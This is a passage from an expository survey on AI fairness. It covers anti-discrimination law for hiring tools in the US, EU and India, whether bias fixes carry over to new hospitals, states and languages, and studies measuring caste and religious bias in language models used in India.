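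Employers have more freedom before they use a test. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled against the city, which lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the court also said that an employer may consider, when designing a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. This suggests the following division, though courts have hardly begun to apply it to AI:

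| Method | Position in American hiring |
|---|---|
| Predicting a better outcome, or collecting more data | Lowest risk, since every applicant faces the same test |
| Choosing the least unequal of several accurate models before use | Probably lawful if the model then treats everyone by the same rule |
| Reweighing or constrained training, with race used only in training | Less certain, because race affects the model but not the rule applied to each person |
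| Different thresholds by race or sex | Forbidden for employment-related tests |

American employers therefore can't use the method that did best in Cruz and Hardt's tests. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act similarly forbids lenders to treat applicants differently by race or sex. Public bodies must also satisfy the Constitution. If the Kansas county had used race to allocate places in its mental-health programme, courts would have applied their most demanding test, which few racial classifications pass.

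European law is slightly more permissive of measures that favour a disadvantaged group. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that let a man's individual circumstances override the preference. A fixed lower threshold for women looks more like the *Kalanke* rule than the *Marschall* one. The AI Act's permission to use sensitive data doesn't change this, because it is an exception to data protection law, not to equality law.

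India's constitution allows the state to reserve public jobs and university places for disadvantaged castes and tribes, and examining bodies routinely publish a different qualifying mark for each category. A public recruiter there could presumably set separate cut-offs on an AI score within its quotas, although an American city that did so would be breaking the law.

### India's voluntary approach

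India has no law that requires a developer or employer to test an AI system for bias, publish the results or tell applicants that it uses one. The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released in November 2025, list fairness and equity among their principles but conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now. They rely on existing laws and voluntary measures.

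India's most detailed official method comes from the telecom ministry, whose Telecommunication Engineering Centre published a voluntary standard in 2023 for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. The assessor first judges the risk of bias, then chooses fairness measures and acceptable thresholds for them, and finally tests the system. This process resembles the one in the European draft, but no Indian law gives companies a reason to follow the standard.

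In September 2025, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2025) proposed adopting a 2021 international technical report, unchanged, as a second standard. This would give Indian developers a common vocabulary and set of methods, but a text written for every country is unlikely to cover caste in much detail.

India's constitution bans discrimination based on caste, religion and sex, but the ban applies mainly to the state, so it offers more protection to a person turned away by a welfare office than to one rejected by a private company. Separate statutes cover private employers in some situations, such as unequal pay for women or discrimination against disabled people. India has no general counterpart to Title VII that a rejected applicant could use to challenge a private employer's software for its unequal effect on castes or religious groups.

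## Does a fix made for one population work for another?

An Indian company that wants to reduce bias in its software will often start from methods, models and test data made elsewhere, many of them American. The same question arises within a country when a hospital buys a tool that another hospital helped to build. A fairness intervention transfers if it still narrows the gap between groups in the new place, but some fail to narrow it and a few widen it.

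### Why a fix can fail elsewhere

The outcome may be more common in one place than another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used six collections of chest X-rays. Fluid around the lungs appeared in 38.6% of the images from Stanford, California, and 5.9% of those from Alicante, Spain. The inputs may also differ, because hospitals use different scanners and employers use different forms. A postcode may be a strong proxy for race in an American city but a weak one for caste in an Indian city. Labels can be less reliable at one site, for instance if its doctors miss a disease more often in women.

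Even the relevant groups may differ between populations. Only two of the six X-ray collections record patients' race, so nobody could check a correction for racial bias on the other four.

Suppose a hospital uses software that scores patients for a disease, and 100 people in each of two groups have it. With a threshold of 0.6, the software finds 80 of them in group A but only 55 in group B. The hospital lowers B's threshold to 0.4, which equalises the true positive rates at 80%. Two other hospitals then adopt the same software and thresholds:

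| | First hospital | Second hospital | Third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people in B who score 0.6 or more | 55 | 40 | 80 |
| Ill people in B who score from 0.4 to 0.6 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Ill people in B who score below 0.4 | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| True positive rate in B (threshold 0.4) | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| True positive rate in A (threshold 0.6) | 80% | 80% | 80% |

At the second hospital, patients in group B come in earlier, when the disease is harder to see, so the correction is too small. At the third, the correction creates a gap between the groups. B's low scores at the first hospital came from an old scanner that the third doesn't have, and a single threshold of 0.6 would have found 80% of cases in each group at the third.

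A change in base rates alone would not have this effect. Suppose each group at the first hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and the software flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. It then flags 80 ill and 90 healthy people in each group. At a fourth hospital, the disease is twice as common in B, but scores are distributed as before among both the ill and the healthy. The software flags 160 of B's 200 ill people, still 80%, and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, still 10%. It therefore still satisfies equalized odds but no longer satisfies demographic parity, because it flags 240 people in B and 170 in A. Precision rises from 47% to 67% in B and stays at 47% in A.

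In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) give general conditions under which a model's fairness gaps stay the same in a new population. Let X be the model's inputs, Y the outcome and A the person's group. The equalized odds gap stays the same if P(X | Y, A) is the same in both populations, meaning that people with the same outcome and group have the same distribution of inputs. The demographic parity gap stays the same if P(X | A) is the same in both. In practice, moving a model to a new population often breaks both conditions.

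### Moving a model between American states

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used US census surveys to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained models on individual states, adjusted the thresholds so that selection rates there were equal across racial groups (demographic parity), and applied each model unchanged in the other 49 states. Both accuracy and the gap in selection rates varied widely from state to state and could move in either direction, so a model that satisfied demographic parity in the state it was trained on could easily violate it in another.

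Fairness varied much less over time than across states, and Ding and colleagues could not explain why. A national model from 2014 became slightly less accurate on data from each later year up to 2018, but the gap in selection rates hardly changed, with or without a fairness intervention. However, four years is a short period, and it contained no shock comparable to a pandemic.

### Clinics and intensive care

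Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information, using data from 12,024 American patients. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on other American patients, but by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 patients from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older and had a different mix of conditions. Older women with one common kind of growth also had more photographs each, with a median of five in Colombia and three in the United States.

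Nobody had applied a fairness intervention to that model, so it shows only that equal performance can disappear. A second test, on records from a Boston hospital, included a correction. The model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days. It learned from 17,641 patients in general units, and the researchers then tried it on 10,442 patients in the hospital's cardiac units. They adjusted its predictions in the general units to satisfy equalized odds by age:

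| | General units, before | General units, after | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest accuracy gap between age groups | about 7 points | 0.8 points | about 7 points | 11.4 points |
| Equalized odds gap | about 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The correction almost eliminated the problem in the general units, where the researchers made it, but made things worse in the same hospital's cardiac units. One likely reason is that the original model served patients aged 45 to 64 worse than others in the general units but better in the cardiac units. An adjustment in their favour would then widen the existing gap in the cardiac units.

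### Which models stayed fair at new sites?

Two examples can't show how often this happens. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, using four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. They then tested the models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. To measure fairness, they compared how often the models missed illness in each group.

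In Boston, the rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults, and several interventions closed that gap with little loss of overall performance. But the fairest models in Boston were often not the fairest elsewhere. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness at the new sites was 0.98. For detecting collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of task and grouping and weakly positive in 3 more. In the other 8, fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide to fairness at the new sites.

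Yang and colleagues got smaller gaps at the new sites by choosing the model whose internal features revealed the least about the patient's group than by choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. To measure what the features revealed, they froze each disease model and trained a second, simple model to predict age, sex or race from them. They compared ways of choosing a model using only the original data, across 42 combinations of collection, task and grouping. Among the training methods, a form of adversarial training, which tries to remove information about the group, did best on average.

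Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, warn against treating this as a rule. If a disease is more common in one group, the features a good model uses to predict illness will usually also contain some information about group membership. Removing all of that information makes the model select both groups at the same rate. With base rates of 50% and 20%, as in the earlier hiring example, the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least 30%. On Dutch census records, removing the information completely raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and made the predictions much less accurate.

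They recommend distinguishing this from a weaker condition, which lets the features reveal the group only through the outcome. Among ill people, for example, the features would be distributed the same way in both groups. Parikh and colleagues prove that a model that meets the weaker condition still meets it when only the base rates change, whereas the stricter condition generally fails. On the Dutch records, enforcing the weaker condition cut the equalized odds gap to 0.03 with almost no loss of performance. In medicine, however, if ill patients in one group are more severely ill, matching the groups' features hides the difference.

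The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known methods don't remove the information completely, and they think this explains the good results in earlier work. Removing some of it may stop a model from using sex or race as a shortcut, but removing all of it destroys medical information. However, Parikh and colleagues trained and tested their models at the same base rates, so their claim about new populations rests on the proof. Yang and colleagues have better evidence on actual new sites.

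### Debiasing in English, tested in 20 languages

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they reduce bias in English and hope the effect reaches other languages. The training can also damage the model's command of those languages. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, measured both effects. They began with seven open models and 20 languages, including English, but dropped three models that too often replied in the wrong language. Llama 3, for example, wrote only 15% of its replies entirely in the language of the prompt. The researchers trained the other four models, plus earlier versions of two of them, only in English.

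They used the two kinds of training described earlier, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. They measured bias with three translated tests, each covering between four and nine languages, and toxicity, meaning insults, threats and other abusive text, in 17:

| English training data | Method | Effect in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| About 95,000 sentences with the group changed, such as "women like shopping" to "men like shopping" | Fine-tuning | Bias fell on all three tests in nearly all cases |
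| 1,100 prompts, each with a biased and an unbiased answer | Preference optimisation | Bias fell on all three tests only for the two Aya models, which their maker trained on 23 languages |
| About 95,000 inoffensive comments from news sites | Fine-tuning | Toxicity rose |
| 25,000 prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation | Preference optimisation | Toxicity fell in every model |

The toxicity score came from an automatic rater. For each prompt, the model wrote 25 continuations, and the researchers took the most toxic one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages outside English were:

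| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning on comments | After preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 0.541 | 0.570 | 0.318 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.284 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.481 | 0.559 | 0.442 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.539 | 0.571 | 0.341 |

The method seems to matter as well as the data. Fine-tuning on only the non-toxic continuations from the preference data also raised toxicity, so the models apparently needed examples of what to avoid. The comparison is less clear for bias because there was so little preference data. Neplenbroek and colleagues think a larger preference dataset might have worked as well as fine-tuning.

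In the Gemma and Llama models, detoxification tended to reduce toxicity more in languages with more text on the web. The correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and its change in toxicity ranged from −0.30 to −0.60. The two Aya models showed no link. The link between a language's share and its change in bias was significant in only one model, perhaps because the test covered so few languages. Similarity to English in grammar, geography or language family did not predict the results. For example, detoxification worked poorly in Dutch, which is closely related to English.

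Every successful transfer also made the models worse in some other way. Fine-tuning against bias made them much worse at answering questions and staying in the prompt's language, and it made their replies less varied. Detoxification made both Aya models less fluent and made Llama 3.1 switch languages more often. In one example, a toxic reply to a German prompt became harmless but was no longer in German. This switching does not explain the lower toxicity scores, which count only replies in the prompt's language, but a user who asks a question in German and gets an answer in English benefits little from the fix.

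Earlier studies were more hopeful. Neplenbroek and colleagues describe work by Lauscher and colleagues (2021), whose debiasing carried over from English to six other languages, and promising results from two groups in 2023. Those two groups studied models that fill in missing words and don't write replies, so debiasing couldn't make replies drift into English. Both the older and newer studies found that bias can fall in other languages, but the newer work also found side effects such as this drift, which matter more now that people use language models to write.

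Two of the three bias tests target stereotypes common in the United States, so a lower score on either in another language may be weak evidence about the prejudices of its speakers. Newer models also behave differently across languages. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 4,900 prompts in both English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of them in English and none in Swahili, which suggests that its training to refuse depends on English wording. An audit only in English would have missed this gap, as well as the differences in the rate of stereotypes, which reached 12 percentage points for some kinds of bias.

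### Using data from the new population

The most direct remedy is to repeat the intervention with local data. Ding and colleagues compared one national income model with separate models for each state, then combined the states' results:

| | National model: accuracy | National model: white–Black gap in selection rates | State models: accuracy | State models: white–Black gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
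| No intervention | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Rewriting the data to hide race | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Group thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Working state by state improved accuracy by about a point with or without an intervention, so most of that gain probably comes from the local models. The local fix clearly narrowed the gap only for the method that rewrites the data. Thresholds set nationally already balanced the national totals, but setting them locally may still be worthwhile because individual states can have large gaps even when the national totals are balanced.

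A method may also work for a new population when a model fitted to the old one does not. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) describes applying the same fairness constraint to income data from California and Texas, with a new model for each state. The constraint left 34.4% of the original disparity in California and 35.7% in Texas, though the states differ in income and in the relative size of the two groups.

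Training on more data from many places is a weaker remedy. A review of radiology AI, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reports that training on data from several centres improved performance at new sites, but it covered overall performance, not fairness. Ding and colleagues found a larger racial gap in true positive rates with 1.6 million records from 2018 (14.8 points) than with 50,000 records from 1994 (11.5 points). The comparison is rough because the $50,000 income threshold was worth much more in 1994.

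Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend training language models to reduce bias in the language people will use. They did not test this, and suitable data are scarce in languages other than English.

### Methods that tolerate differences

Other researchers try to build models that need no local adjustment. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trained several methods on Californian data about public health insurance and tested them in eight states, including California. In every state, its own method came closest to equal true positive rates for men and women. Three standard fairness methods did little better than an ordinary model, even in California, so their weak results in the other states do not show that their benefits failed to transfer.

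Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, present a method that guarantees stable results when the groups' shares of the population change. If a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of the other, its overall selection rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from 0% to 100% of the population. Their method limits this kind of change. But the guarantee assumes that the people within each group stay the same, and in that case any fixed model would keep the same gap between groups. The guarantee would not cover the Colombian patients, whose conditions and photographs differed as well as their ages.

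*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that retraining the last part of a chest X-ray model, combined with a procedure for choosing informative examples, reduced bias by sex, age and race, both on data from the original source and on data from another. Both datasets came from large American hospitals, so this was a smaller change in population than moving a model from Boston to Hanoi.

*Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used translated TED talks to build a shared numerical space in which sentences with the same meaning in different languages lie close together. Debiasing in that space transferred between languages significantly better than debiasing a language model's own representations. The test covered English, French, German and Dutch, which are closely related and have plenty of text available.

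### Retesting and recalibrating locally

No method yet removes the need to test a system where people will use it. Schrouff and colleagues suggest first running it without acting on its output. A study of opioid prescribing, *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, tests the model in three stages: on its original data, on the new site's data, and again after retraining it there. If retraining closes a gap, the imported model probably caused it; if not, the cause may be the local records or the choice of outcome.

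Researchers rarely test whether a bias fix made for one population works for another. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of software that reads scans of unborn babies. Researchers tested the software at an outside centre in 27 of the studies and checked fairness in 11. None confirmed in a prospective trial that a bias fix worked. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require outside testing of clinical AI.

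Small hospitals may also have too few patients to detect such a gap reliably. In the earlier example, the second hospital's true positive rates were 80% and 60%. That gap is statistically significant with 100 ill people in each group (z ≈ 3.1), but not with 20 (z ≈ 1.4). If 5% of patients have the disease, a hospital needs about 2,000 patients from each group to find 100 who are ill.

An auditor also can't assume that a disparity limit set for one city will work in another. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated audits of decisions about people in different neighbourhoods. Even a fair system produces some disparity by chance, and how much depends on where the groups live. Audits using a limit from another population wrongly flagged up to 21.0% of fair systems. With a limit set on the local population, they wrongly flagged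 between 3.4% and 6.2%, close to the intended 5%. But audits using the local limit caught only 22.4% of unfair systems, compared with 27.4% using the borrowed one, so a pass would still be weak evidence of fairness.

If local tests show that a model's risk estimates are consistently too high or too low, the hospital can recalibrate them. *External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models* compared surgical patients at two sites. Serious heart complications affected 3.8% of patients where the models were developed and 10.1% at the new site, and every model underestimated the risk there. If only the base rate had changed, from p₁ to p₂, the correction would be

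new odds = old odds × [p₂/(1 − p₂)] / [p₁/(1 − p₁)]

The correction multiplies the odds by about 2.8, so an estimated risk of 5% becomes 13%. But the new patients were also older and had three times the rate of emergency surgery. A model that already accounts for age and urgency would raise its estimates for them anyway, and applying the full correction as well could make those estimates too high. Fitting the correction to local outcomes is safer.

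One correction for everybody may not make the scores fair. If a disease has become more common only in group B, a shared adjustment will overstate the risk in A and understate it in B. Separate adjustments need outcome data for each group, and American employers can't adjust test scores by race or sex. A hospital should also recheck its thresholds after recalibrating. With a cut-off of 10%, a patient whose estimate rises from 5% to 13% now qualifies for treatment, and if more such patients come from one group than the other, the true positive rates will change again.

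## Does bias mitigation reach users of Indian languages?

Anyone who retests an imported system has to know which groups to compare. Most bias tests come from the United States and focus on race and sex. People in India also face discrimination by caste, religion, region and language, and developers who don't know the stereotypes involved are unlikely to have trained a model to avoid them.

Caste is a hereditary ranking that began in Hinduism and also exists among Indians of other religions. The traditional order puts Brahmins (priests and teachers) first, then Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers). Dalits, formerly called "untouchables", are outside this order and rank below all four groups. Adivasis, India's tribal peoples, are also outside it. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the government's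 official categories for disadvantaged castes and tribes include 64% of the population. Caste discrimination can therefore harm a majority of Indians, and a bias test cannot reasonably overlook them.

Few people state their caste when they apply for a job or ask a chatbot for help, but a surname often reveals it. Agarwal and Goyal, for example, suggest the Baniya merchant caste. Deleting caste from a dataset leaves a strong proxy if surnames remain. Names are still unreliable for auditors, because Kumar is common in many castes, and the first name Sameer suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others.

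The records have gaps too. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed experts on Indian society and technology for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), and warn that people with little internet access, among them many women, villagers and Adivasis, can be missing from data that companies collect online. When a family shares a phone, one record can also mix several people's behaviour.

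### Rebuilding an American test for India

*BharatBBQ* adapts BBQ, the multiple-choice test described earlier, to Indian stereotypes. The researchers collected 241 survey responses from across India and kept the stereotypes that at least three people mentioned. They added others from earlier studies and looked for a reliable article or paper to support each one, which left 307. They dropped BBQ's questions about race and went through the remaining templates one by one:

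| Decision | Templates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | 16 | A question about a banking scam that relied on a stereotype of Jews as greedy |
| Adapt | 20 | A question about a bombing, where "Pakistani" replaced nationalities such as Iraqi and Syrian |
| Keep | 164 | Most questions about age, disability and sex |
| Write from scratch | 139 | Questions about caste, region, and combinations such as religion and sex |

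The 323 templates in the final test produce 49,108 questions in each of eight languages: English, Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Odia and Assamese. A machine translated the English questions and then translated them back, and human annotators corrected those whose meaning had changed. Using the same questions in every language makes the languages easier to compare, but a translated Tamil question may miss how Tamil speakers would express a prejudice.

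The researchers tested five families of fairly small open models and reported more bias in Indian languages than in English for nearly every model. When the context was ambiguous and the right answer was "unknown", Gemma 2 9B's bias score was 0.025 in English and 0.15 in Bengali, while Bloomz's was 0.10 in English and 0.25 in Telugu.

Those two comparisons are weaker than they look. For ambiguous questions, *BharatBBQ*'s bias score counts how often the model names the stereotyped group, subtracts how often it names the other group, and divides by the number of questions. But half of the questions ask who fits the stereotype and half ask who doesn't, so a thoroughly prejudiced model names each group equally often and scores zero. The researchers noticed the problem and added a "stereotypical bias score", the share of questions to which the model gives the prejudiced answer. That has a different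 weakness, as four imaginary models show:

| What the model does with ambiguous questions | *BharatBBQ* bias score | Stereotypical bias score | Original BBQ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the prejudiced answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always names the stereotyped group, whatever the question | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Picks one of the two people at random | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always answers "unknown" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

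The choice of formula can change whether a model appears biased. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.08 for caste on *BharatBBQ*'s ambiguous English questions, which looks like no bias. A later study used the original BBQ formula and scored the same model at 0.48 on caste questions taken largely from the same source. The two studies also used different prompts and selections of questions, but the formula probably explains much of the difference.

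The evidence is better for questions whose context contains the answer. For these, *BharatBBQ* compares how often a model is right when the facts fit the stereotype with how often it is right when they contradict it. Random guessing scores zero, as it should. On this measure, too, nearly every model did worse in Indian languages. Stereotypes therefore do seem more likely to override stated facts in a language such as Bengali than in English. It is less clear whether the models are also more likely to guess from a stereotype when the context doesn't contain the answer. On these ambiguous questions, the stereotypical bias score was often worse in English, partly because some models seldom answered "unknown" in English.

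The models were generally more biased on *BharatBBQ* than on BBQ even when both were in English, so the change in stereotypes matters as well as the change in language. Gemma, for example, gave the prejudiced answer to 25% of the age questions in BBQ and 47% of those in *BharatBBQ*. A developer who used only the American test would have underestimated how biased the models are for English-speaking users in India, too.

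### Tests with more groups and longer answers

*FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) covers far more identities: 24 castes, 12 religions, 30 regional groups and 19 tribes. Sociologists helped choose the topics, GPT-4o drafted 20,000 scenarios, and people checked the scenarios. In some, a model judges which of two versions of a story is more plausible, one with a Hindu pickpocket or one with a Muslim pickpocket. In others, it picks the likely winner of a scholarship from two groups, or gives advice to someone whose group is stated.

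The researchers treated each choice a model made between two groups as a match and rated the groups as chess players are rated, separately for good and bad events. They counted a model as biased against a group if it chose that group more often for bad events. Across 14 models, marginalised groups such as Dalits tended to face this bias. The models also gave some groups more detailed and sympathetic advice than others. In one writing task, the prompt mentioned two groups and two stereotypes without connecting them, and some models attached the stereotypes to the expected groups more than 70% of the time. Asking the models to explain their choices did not reliably reduce bias.

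*IndiCASA* (2025) is designed to score free text instead of fixed choices. It trains an encoder, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, to place stereotyped sentences in one cluster and sentences that contradict the stereotype in another. The encoder can then measure how close a language model's output is to each cluster. It separated the two kinds of sentence well for caste but poorly for religion, so a low score for religious bias could mean that the encoder failed to detect it.

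### Caste bias in commercial models

In March 2025 Dhiraj Singha, a Dalit sociologist, asked ChatGPT to polish the English in a fellowship application. It also changed his surname to Sharma, a name associated with privileged castes. The application did not mention his surname, and ChatGPT had apparently based the name on the "s" in his email address. Christopher describes the case in *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias*, an October 2025 MIT Technology Review investigation, and reports that tests found caste bias in both GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias*, from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, reports that GPT-5 often answered "Dalit" when researchers asked it to complete "The sewage cleaner is".

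The Center tried similar prompts on Grok, Gemini and Claude. All three gave names associated with dominant castes, such as Amit Sharma, when asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office. The Center also asked for the name of someone doing manual scavenging, the illegal but persistent practice of removing human waste by hand. Grok answered Ramesh Valmiki, whose surname is linked to communities forced into this work. Gemini and Claude gave names less clearly linked to those communities. None of the three refused or mentioned that the practice is discriminatory.

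Gemini also removed the word "Dalit" when it polished an email from a man who had introduced himself as a Dalit researcher. Claude kept the word in one biography and deleted it from another. Developers may have trained these models to avoid mentioning caste, or the models may just have learned what professional biographies usually look like. Either way, a test that counts insults and stereotypes would miss the deletion. The audit gives examples rather than rates, so it doesn't show how often these answers occur, and it doesn't identify the versions of the models.

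In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They made 25 versions of each of 200 anonymised profiles from the Indian matrimonial site Shaadi.com, one for every combination of five castes and five income levels. Five models, including GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Indian model BharatGPT, rated the profiles from 1 to 10 from the viewpoint of a possible bride or groom of a stated caste. When GPT-5-nano took the viewpoint of a Brahmin man, it rated the social acceptability of a Brahmin woman about 3.3 points higher than that of a Dalit woman with an otherwise identical profile. Moving a woman from the highest income level to the lowest lowered her rating by only about 0.3 points.

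Ratings generally fell as the distance between the two castes grew, and BharatGPT's ratings for Dalits were lower too, so training a model for India did not solve the problem. But the prompt described the person as coming from a traditional family and asked about social acceptance. Only about 5% of marriages in a 2012 Indian survey were between people of different castes, so a low score may accurately reflect how the family would react. Such scores would still do harm if a matchmaking service used them to decide whose profile to show.

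Seth and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states and compared the religions and castes in them with official population figures. Dominant groups appeared far more often than their share of the population warranted. Seth and colleagues suspect that the model exaggerates imbalances in its training data. If 80% of the wedding stories in that data were Hindu, for example, a model that always produced the most common kind would make every wedding Hindu.

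Newer models do better on some of these tests. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, replaced the names of groups in BBQ-style questions with cues, such as a person who wears a *janeu*, the sacred thread associated with Brahmins. They scored the answers to ambiguous questions with the original BBQ formula, on which 1 is complete stereotyping:

| | Group named | Cue only | Cue only, caste questions |
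|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight open models | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The third closed model, GPT-5-mini, scored 0.12 when the question named the group and 0.09 when it gave only a cue. The closed models were clearly less biased than the open ones, but they answered only 600 questions, so their scores for caste alone are uncertain. Only ten people in India checked the caste cues. Still, caste had by far the highest average among the open models. The pattern resembles the dialect prejudice described earlier, where models spoke well of African Americans but rated African American dialect badly. For caste, however, several open models were already quite biased when the question named the group.

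None of these later studies repeats the MIT Technology Review test on a newer OpenAI model, so they cannot show whether OpenAI has fixed the faults the magazine found. A month after the article, OpenAI released a test described in *Introducing IndQA* (2025), with 2,278 questions in 12 languages on subjects such as food, law and literature, written with 261 Indian experts. The test measures knowledge of Indian culture rather than prejudice. Its scores also can't show whether Hindi speakers get worse answers than English speakers, because each language has different questions.

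### Does mitigation work on Indian stereotypes?

Most of this research measures bias without trying to reduce it. The clearest test of a remedy is again from Vedula and colleagues, who tried three kinds of prompt. An instruction to be fair cut the open models' average score on cue-only questions from 0.31 to 0.13, and so did asking for step-by-step reasoning. Adding five solved examples to the fairness instruction cut it to 0.06. The gains were smallest for caste:

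| Cue-only questions, open models | No intervention | Instruction and five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Caste | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Wealth and class | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Region | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Religion | 0.11 | 0.02 |

With examples in the prompt, caste bias fell by about 60% and class bias by about 90%, but Llama 3.3 70B still scored 0.56 on caste. The improvement may overstate the benefit to users, because the examples came from the same dataset as the test questions and showed the model that "unknown" was often the right answer, an option that real requests often lack.

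That experiment was in English. *BharatBBQ* provides some evidence from Indian languages, since it also reports results with two solved examples in the prompt. Stereotyped answers generally became less common across models and languages. This is encouraging and close to a direct test of transfer, but it has the same weakness as the English experiment. The reported averages also don't show whether caste bias fell as much as other kinds, or whether Assamese speakers benefited as much as English speakers.

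Vaguer requests were less effective. Seth and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo the stories it had already written and asked for "another" story or "a different" story. The range of castes and religions sometimes improved, but not consistently. The prompts never mentioned what should differ, so the model could comply by changing the plot. Users may well get a story about a Muslim wedding in Rajasthan if they ask for one, but they will rarely see one otherwise.

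A developer can intervene earlier, in the training text. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes a large collection of artificial text for training models in Indian languages, with a step meant to remove bias. To check the step, the researchers measured how closely words in Hindi textbook-style passages were associated with Islam (positive scores) or Hinduism (negative scores). Some of the results were:

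| Hindi word, translated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist | 0.081 | 0.073 |
| Violent | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| Extremist | 0.131 | 0.130 |
| Fanatical | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| Peaceful | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Compassionate | −0.101 | −0.082 |

The changes are small, and some go the wrong way. Seven hostile words leaned towards Islam before the step, and their average score fell only from 0.080 to 0.077. "Peaceful" also moved away from Islam, which is the wrong direction. These scores describe the text, not the behaviour of a model trained on it. A small change repeated across billions of words could matter, but the only way to find out would be to compare two models, one trained on each version of the text.

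*AMBEDKAR* (2025), named after B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit jurist who led the drafting of India's constitution, intervenes while the model is writing. A second model checks the first during decoding, the step in which a model chooses its next words. Neither model needs retraining. The researchers report lower and more even caste bias in several combinations, such as GPT-2 Large with Llama 3.2. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, so some of the gain may come from adding a much newer model rather than from the fairness method. An Indian model, SUTRA-Light, showed comparatively high bias in Hindi, which the researchers take as a sign of how hard the problem is in languages with less training data.

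Work on gender bias has gone furthest in adapting debiasing to Indian languages. Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023), in *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, extended an English test to several of these languages with the help of human annotators and tried debiasing methods on multilingual models. Those models fill in missing words, so the results may not apply to chatbots that write whole answers. The study also does not cover caste or religion. The study of debiasing across 20 languages used chatbots, but it tested Hindi only for toxic language, and its stereotype tests included no Indian language.

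### Is English-centred training to blame?

It is tempting to explain worse results in Indian languages by the fact that companies do most of their safety training in English. Bhatnagar (2026), in *Safety Alignment Illusion*, argues for this explanation with a test in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians speak and type. For six open models, the test compares how natural the model finds a stereotyped ending and an opposite one. The paper concludes that bias was lowest in English, but its own averages do not show that:

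| Language | Average bias, open models |
|---|---|
| Bengali | 1.46 |
| Hindi | 1.41 |
| English | 1.40 |
| Marathi | 1.39 |
| Tamil | 1.38 |
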